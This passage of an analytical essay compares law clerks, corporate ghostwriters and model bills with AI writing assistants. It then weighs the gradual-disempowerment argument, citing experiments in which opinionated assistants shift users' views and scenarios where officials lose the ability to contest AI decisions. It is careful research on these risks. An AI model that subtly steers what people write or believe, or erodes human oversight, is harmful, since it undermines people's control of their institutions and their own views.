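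Opinions also roughly doubled in length over that period, and length alone can raise V. Suppose a justice uses "would" at a rate of 0.2% in half of her opinions and 0.4% in the rest. In opinions of 1,000 words, the expected count is 3 and the typical counts are 2 and 4, so each opinion adds 1²/3, or 0.33, to the sum. In opinions of 2,000 words, the expected count is 6 and the typical counts are 4 and 8, so each adds 2²/6, or 0.67. The part of V that exceeds 1 doubles, even though her style is no more variable. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by dividing that excess by the average length.

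| Judge | Reputed practice | Average words per opinion | V | (V − 1) per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook | Wrote nearly all his opinions | 2,400 | 2.42 | 0.59 |
| Posner | Wrote his own opinions | 2,714 | 2.60 | 0.59 |
| Douglas | Wrote his own opinions | 2,069 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
| Scalia | Took part in first drafts | 4,317 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| Rehnquist | Clerks drafted almost all | 3,458 | 3.01 | 0.58 |
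| Blackmun | Delegated much of the writing | 4,353 | 3.70 | 0.62 |

After the correction, the judges who wrote for themselves no longer stand out. This doesn't show that clerks had no effect, because the correction is probably too strong, as variations in style partly even out within a long opinion. But it might explain Rosenthal and Yoon's puzzling finding that three justices had lower scores for their dissents than for their majority opinions, since dissents are typically shorter.

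Even without the correction, V is a poor guide to individual justices. William Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost every case, yet he scored lower than Antonin Scalia. Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge that they can't verify what the score measures, since some justices may vary more and some clerks imitate their justice well.

Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, compared each justice's writing in one year with the same justice's writing in other years. They link the growing role of clerks to less consistency within each justice's work but more consistency across the court in any one year. The trend could have other causes, since much else changed over the same decades. If clerks are responsible, the justices may sound more alike because the clerks who draft their opinions come from the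 same few law schools.

### Clerks and the justices' votes

Style can suggest who wrote an opinion but not who decided the case. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) studied the decisions, using 66,209 votes that justices cast between 1960 and 2009. It placed clerks on a scale from liberal to conservative based on their political donations, which 72% of the 1,599 clerks had made at some point in their lives.

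A conservative justice may vote conservatively and also prefer conservative clerks, so a simple correlation would prove nothing. Bonica and colleagues got around this by using the hiring calendar. Former clerks they surveyed had received their offers ten months before starting, on average. A new group of clerks therefore reflects what the justice thought some time ago, and any shift in votes when the group arrives is more likely to be the clerks' doing. The researchers compared consecutive terms:

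change in conservative vote share = β × change in clerks' average ideology

They also adjusted for trends in each justice's voting and for differences between terms. Their estimate of β was 0.010. The average gap between a justice's most liberal and most conservative group of clerks was 1.96 units, so the effect of replacing one with the other is:

1.96 × 0.010 ≈ 0.02

That is two percentage points, or about 4% more conservative votes. In the 2000s the court decided about 92 cases a term, so the most conservative clerks would have changed fewer than two of a justice's votes in a year. The missing clerks make the measure less accurate, and a simulation suggests that the true effect could be twice as large, or still fewer than four votes. Justices' votes in the two terms before the clerks arrived and the two after they left showed no clear relation to the clerks' politics, which supports the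 view that the clerks caused the shift.

The effect was much larger in some cases, at 17% in those that made the front page of the *New York Times*, 22% in those that experts considered legally major, and 12% in closely divided ones. In the remaining cases it was close to zero. If justices were leaving decisions to their clerks, they would presumably do so in minor cases that interested them little. Bonica and colleagues therefore think that clerks mostly persuade their justices. For the measures of publicity and legal importance, the pattern was similar when they left out unanimous decisions, which weakens the objection that minor cases are too easy for a clerk to make any difference.

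The method can detect only influence that follows political lines. In a technical dispute over pension rules, liberal and conservative clerks might all recommend the same result. A justice who always accepted the recommendation would have delegated the decision, but the data would not show it.

The study also tested whether clerks have more influence on justices who leave more of the writing to them. For justices whose clerks write the first drafts, the estimate of β was higher by 0.017, with a standard error of 0.018. The data are compatible with no difference and with an extra effect several times the average. Overall, changing the clerks changed few of the votes, even though clerks wrote much of the court's text for a good part of this period. People can evidently hand over much of the wording and still make most of the decisions themselves.

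A draft can nevertheless change a decision. In 1962 or 1963 Posner, then a clerk to William Brennan, misunderstood his instructions in *Sanders v. United States* and drafted an opinion for the opposite of the outcome the justices had agreed on. Brennan and the other justices found it convincing enough to change their votes. They had read the draft and knew their earlier decision, so they could judge whether the draft's argument was better than their own.

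A justice's vote is also only part of the decision, because later courts follow the reasoning. Rehnquist defended the use of clerks but insisted that a justice keep control of "the explanation of the outcome" as well as the outcome. By that standard, the ICLR reviewers who seem to have chosen their own scores but let a model supply the reasons kept control of only part of what they were responsible for.

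### Drafters with aims of their own

Unlike a law clerk, who works for the justice who signs, some ghostwriters work for a company that needs somebody else's signature. In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that Merck employees or medical publishing companies had prepared manuscripts on the company's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, and that Merck had then recruited academics to appear as authors. One draft of a trial report listed the lead author as "External author?". Of 72 published review articles, only half disclosed Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author.

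Adriane Fugh-Berman reported a similar practice in *PLoS Medicine* in 2010. The drug company Wyeth had paid the firm DesignWrite to produce articles that played down the harms of menopausal hormone therapy and promoted unproven benefits. Both investigations relied on internal documents that came out in lawsuits. The published articles looked like ordinary medical writing, so readers could not have told from the text alone that a company had chosen the message before the author was involved.

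An academic who signed such an article could usually read it and ask for changes, but that was weak protection. A careful reader might correct a wrong dose and still not notice which studies the company had left out. Reviewing a draft lets the signer change what it says, but the drafter still has much of the control over what to omit.

Legislators can also introduce model bills, written by interest groups, as their own. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that a computer search of state legislation had found more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models and introduced over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law. Some copying was obvious without software. In 2011 a Florida legislator introduced a resolution on corporate taxes that still contained the mission statement of the American Legislative Exchange Council, the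 business-backed group that had written the resolution.

Copying on this scale shows where the text came from but not who chose the policy. A legislator may use a model bill to save time drafting a law they have campaigned for over many years, or may introduce one without understanding what it does. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislators were more likely to use the council's bills when they had less time and fewer staff to develop policy, which suggests that many of them relied on the council for more than wording.

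### Which safeguards carry over to language models

Signers did best when they had a position before the draft arrived. The justices had normally voted by then, and Reagan had a long public record. Anyone can keep this safeguard by writing down a view before opening a chatbot, as ICML advises its reviewers to do. But a person with no view gets less warning from a model than from a human drafter, because a model will usually produce a complete speech from a one-line request. Perlman had to ask what the chairman should say, which gave someone at General Motors a chance to notice that nobody had decided.

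Rival drafts now take almost no effort to produce. Seven alternatives to the Berlin speech took the work of staff in two parts of the government, whereas the councillor could get seven versions of her letter in a minute, including one that argues the opposite position. If she reads them, she may be better informed than most people who had a human ghostwriter. However, the alternatives to Robinson's draft came from officials who disagreed with him and kept pressing their case after he had answered it. Seven letters from one model may all omit the same fact, and nobody will keep arguing with the councillor for the version she rejected.

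When drafts are easier to produce, there is also less time to review each one. A Supreme Court justice writes seven to ten opinions a year, partly because each takes so much work. Suppose the councillor has ten hours a week for letters. If her assistant drafts 20, she can spend half an hour on each. If a model drafts 200, she has three minutes for each, and her signature on each means much less. She could keep to 20 letters and spend the saved hours on checking, but residents who also use models may be sending her ten times as many letters.

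Publishers, courts and conferences still formally hold the signer responsible for AI-written text. In the older cases, the signer could also question the drafter. Whenever the State Department raised a new objection, the communications director called Robinson in to explain why the objection was wrong. Robinson could say where the line came from and why he believed in it. A model will also give reasons for a sentence when asked, some of them perhaps good, but it will often defend the opposite sentence just as readily. Its answer may not describe how it produced the sentence. To find that out, an investigator would need the prompts, just as the investigators of medical ghostwriting needed the companies' files.

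The greatest difference is who controls the drafter. A justice interviews clerks, knows roughly where they stand and can hire somebody who disagrees, as Scalia did when he hired liberals. The user of a model can give it detailed instructions, which an academic could hardly do with Merck's writers. But the company that trained the model sets its defaults and can change them without asking the user. There is no comparable evidence that an AI company has steered what its customers write in the way Merck and Wyeth did. However, a model can have a slant nobody intended, and the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest users would not reliably resist it.

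A slant also matters more when everyone has the same drafter. Suppose 1,000 officials each make 100 decisions, and a drafter's leanings tip two of each official's decisions, close to the effect that clerks had on votes. If half the drafters lean one way and half the other, they tip 1,000 decisions in each direction and the totals balance. If all the officials use one model, it tips 2,000 decisions the same way, while each official sees only two borderline cases.

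## From delegated writing to loss of human influence

A few borderline decisions per official fall far short of people losing control of their institutions. The argument that the spread of AI-written text is an early stage of gradual disempowerment depends on five claims, each building on the ones before it. Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about AI replacing human labour and decisions, but their paper contains a counterpart to each of these claims about writing.

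| Step in the inference | Counterpart in Kulveit and colleagues' argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Models write or edit much of the text that institutions use | AI takes a growing part in producing essays, stories and other culture |
| 2. Models change what the text claims or recommends | Even an AI that only assists "subtly guides what is created" |
| 3. The people who sign the text stop reviewing it, or lose the ability to | AI does more work than people can oversee, and people invest less in skills they expect AI to take over |
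| 4. Institutions act on the result | Politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them |
| 5. People can't regain the influence they lost | Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other, and competition punishes anyone who holds back |

Prevalence figures support only the first step. Suppose someone is certain of that step and gives each of the other four a 60% chance, provided the steps before it hold. The chance that the whole inference is right is then:

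0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

If the share of AI-written text doubled next year, the answer would still be 13%, unless the new figures also provided evidence about the later steps.

### Control and participation

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving them. One is explicit control, such as voting, boycotting a company or, in the case of writing, rejecting a draft. The other is implicit alignment, which arises because institutions can't run without people. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, and so need their citizens less, as an example of what happens when this dependence weakens. They suspect that implicit alignment matters more than people realize, because nobody has seen a society without it.

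The control test covers only the explicit kind. Suppose the councillor's assistant used to draft her letters about the library. The assistant lives in the town, uses the library, and could tell her that a letter was unfair or refuse to write it. If a model now drafts the letters and the councillor checks every word, she has as much control as before. But the assistant has lost some influence, because the council no longer depends on the assistant's cooperation.

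Not every use of a model reduces human influence. A researcher who polishes her English with Claude, and could never have afforded a copy editor, hasn't displaced anyone. The share of AI-written text doesn't show whether it comes from people like her or from councils that have dismissed their staff.

### Handing over decisions openly

People would lose influence most directly by letting models decide. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) describes people deferring to AI on health, law and finance, but concludes that there isn't enough evidence to tell how widespread this is. Severe cases were rare among the conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, and most ICLR reviewers and area chairs seem to have chosen the score or made the decision themselves.

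Delegation could still grow without anyone making an unreasonable choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that handing over each decision may be sensible while the combined effect weakens the institutions people use to challenge decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a system that can only advise gains power as its user stops questioning its advice.

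For example, suppose the councillor checks all of a model's recommendations at first, finds most of them sound, and checks 10% fewer each month. After a year she checks 0.9¹², or 28%, of them. A safety test at launch that measured only how much harm a single answer could do would miss this change, because the harm depends on how often she checks.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this to whole governments. In its imagined scenario, set around 2049, institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more. Officials then lose the expertise to contest the AI's decisions, which makes the arrangement permanent. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it explains how the later steps could follow from one another but is not evidence that they have begun.

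### Losing the skill to judge

Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, uses standard economic models to analyse what happens when text becomes cheap and judgment doesn't. In the first model, a writer with *B* hours to spend can examine

*n* = *B* / (*c* + *s*)

versions of an argument, where *c* is the time it takes to produce a version and *s* the time it takes to check one. With 40 hours, seven hours to write a version and one to check it, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine 20. Even if writing took no time at all, she could examine only 40, because the checking still takes an hour each.

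This is a real benefit, provided she can recognize the best version. The second model treats that ability as a stock that fades without practice:

next year's judgment = (1 − δ) × this year's judgment + new practice

Here δ is the fraction of judgment that fades each year. New practice comes from putting ideas into one's own words, revising them, checking them against sources and getting feedback. Suppose the councillor's judgment stands at 100, a tenth of it fades each year and practice adds 10, so it stays level. If she starts asking a model for her arguments and practice adds only 4, her judgment falls to 94 after one year and about 75 after five, then settles at 40. These numbers are invented. In Fourie's full model, the value of practice also depends on how much judgment a person already has.

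Delegating the first attempt at an argument to a model risks skill loss much more than using the model for editing does. If the councillor works out her case in Polish and has a model translate it, she still gets the practice of forming it, but she loses that practice if she asks the model why the library matters before she has thought about it. She might even get more practice than before if the model criticizes a draft she wrote herself.

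The best evidence Fourie cites is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without access, and those with a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better. When the researchers took the tools away, the first group scored 17% below students who had never had access, but the version with hints largely prevented this loss. Nobody has shown that researchers or officials who delegate writing lose judgment in the same way. An experienced official also has more practice to draw on than a student still learning to argue.

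Studies of finished text would miss such a loss. Fourie discloses using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for mathematical derivations and drafting, and reports checking the results. Readers can judge the paper, but they can't tell from it whether writing it this way made Fourie better or worse at judging the next one.

### Small edits in one direction

Public conclusions could also change without anyone delegating a decision or losing a skill. Suppose a finance officer writes that closing the library "may save £40,000 a year". A colleague has a model tidy the summary for the committee, and it now reads "is likely to save". The press office edits that to "will save". Each writer reads the new sentence, finds it close enough and approves it. The council then votes based on a saving that nobody has confirmed.

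In this example, the editing reading correctly describes how each person used the model, but the outcome is still one of the harms expected from delegation. The two readings are therefore less opposed than they seem. Showing that most people use models as editors would make open delegation and skill loss less worrying, but it would not rule out a loss of human influence like the one in this example.

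This route to lost human influence requires models to change many texts in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models revised student essays in a common direction, but paraphrasing strengthened scientific claims only slightly more often than it weakened them. If half the councils' models turned "may" into "will" and the other half did the reverse, individual decisions would suffer, but public language as a whole might hardly change.

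### Assistants that change their users' opinions

Experiments with deliberately biased assistants show how much a consistent bias could influence what people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, set up to argue either for or against social media. According to 500 people who rated the sentences, participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the assistant's side.

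In a survey afterwards, participants' own opinions had also shifted towards the assistant's, by 0.22 standard deviations when it was favourable and 0.19 when it was critical. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, so most did not simply paste them in.

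For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often arrived before people had finished thinking of their own ideas. The writers then focused on deciding whether they agreed and on developing the points the assistant had raised. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

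The newer experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Dolan reports that in the second experiment, which had 1,097 participants, people who wrote with a biased version of GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while unaided writers didn't move. Telling people about the bias after they had written helped no more than warning them in advance. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily afterwards, but the experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

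Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation is small for one person, but if opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, shifting everyone by that much would produce a 58% majority. If only one person in five wrote with the model, the majority would be under 52%. Both figures assume that the shift lasts, which neither set of experiments tested, and that the model is as consistently biased as one instructed by researchers to favor one side.

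### Ordinary assistants and public debate

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested assistants without an added slant. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version of the paragraph from one of these inputs. Participants could edit it until they felt it reflected their opinion, but in 77% of cases they changed nothing.

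About 10,000 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, rated both versions. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. All three models had similar effects. The table shows the average size of the change across 20 such scales, including ones for clarity and emotion.

| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings |
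|---|---|
| Only a rating of agreement | 10.5 points |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 points |
| A full paragraph to improve | 6.0 points |
| A full paragraph to rewrite | 4.8 points |

Editing changed readers' impressions about half as much as generation did. Writers welcomed much of that change because they liked seeming clearer and better informed, but they objected to seeming more extreme. Even so, warning a new group of 669 writers about such effects made them no more likely to edit the text or prefer their own writing.

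In a further experiment, AI paragraphs were slightly more persuasive than human ones, by 1.4 points out of 100. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI version had changed readers' impressions most, and close to zero where it had changed them little.

These results are good evidence that models can change public language even when writers are free to reject every word. They are weaker evidence that people lose influence over conclusions, because Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to others, not whether the writers changed their minds. If supporters and opponents of a policy both sound more extreme, the debate may become harsher without moving towards either side.

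Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the distortion. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to be closest to that stance cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has little reason to adopt this method.

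### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize against technologies that harm them, and they often resist when they feel something threatens their freedom. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and more recently screenwriters bargained for rules on AI. Governments differ too, so Jedlička doubts that the United States, the European Union and China will all follow the same path.

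This objection challenges the last two steps, since institutions may refuse to act on what models write, and people may force institutions to change course. In academic publishing, for example, ICML has already rejected hundreds of papers because reviewers had broken its rules on language models, and arXiv has stopped accepting unpublished reviews in computer science.

But resistance depends on people noticing what is happening. A union can oppose a plan to replace writers, and a conference can punish a reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot. Organizing against edits that change "may" to "will" is much harder, especially when the people who approved them think the text is theirs.

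Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that states could use AI to suppress protest. Jedlička is right that history gives reasons to expect more conflict than this implies. However, Jedlička also accepts that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an upheaval. The critique gives reason to think an uninterrupted decline into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't rule out the early steps.

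### Wider participation

When writing takes less effort, some people also gain influence they didn't have before. Fourie cites Amano and colleagues' survey of researchers in eight countries. Among those with one English-language paper, researchers from countries where English proficiency is low or moderate reported a rejection because of their English roughly 2.5 times as often as native speakers did. If models remove that barrier, journals will judge more of these researchers on their evidence.

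An experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, which Fourie also cites, supports this. Overall, giving job applicants and entrepreneurs access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate at picking out the strongest, because everyone's prose improved. Accuracy rose for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because poor English had been hiding their ability.

Institutions that act on AI-edited text may still be listening to people as much as before, and can even hear from more of them. A council might, for example, receive letters from residents who could not otherwise have written to it in English. But the evidence so far mostly concerns people who were already publishing, and the benefit shrinks if the models alter what newcomers say or if nobody has time to read the extra text.

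### Taking tasks back

A writer can stop using a chatbot, and an institution can change its rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence or temporary delegation doesn't qualify. The evidence on writing doesn't show that delegation leads to a loss of influence that people can't reverse.

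Taking tasks back may still be slow. In the example based on Fourie's model, five years of reduced practice lowered the councillor's judgment from 100 to 75, and five years of full practice would bring it back only to about 85. Recovery would be harder for an institution if its experienced staff had retired and its younger staff had never learned to do the work unaided, because few people would be left to teach them.

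Kulveit and colleagues expect people not to take tasks back from AI, mainly because of competition. A company that returns to slower human decisions may lose its customers, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. The pressure on a journal or a town council is much weaker. If the councillor's colleagues go back to having people draft all letters, they will have to hire staff and answer fewer residents each week, but no rival council will replace them.
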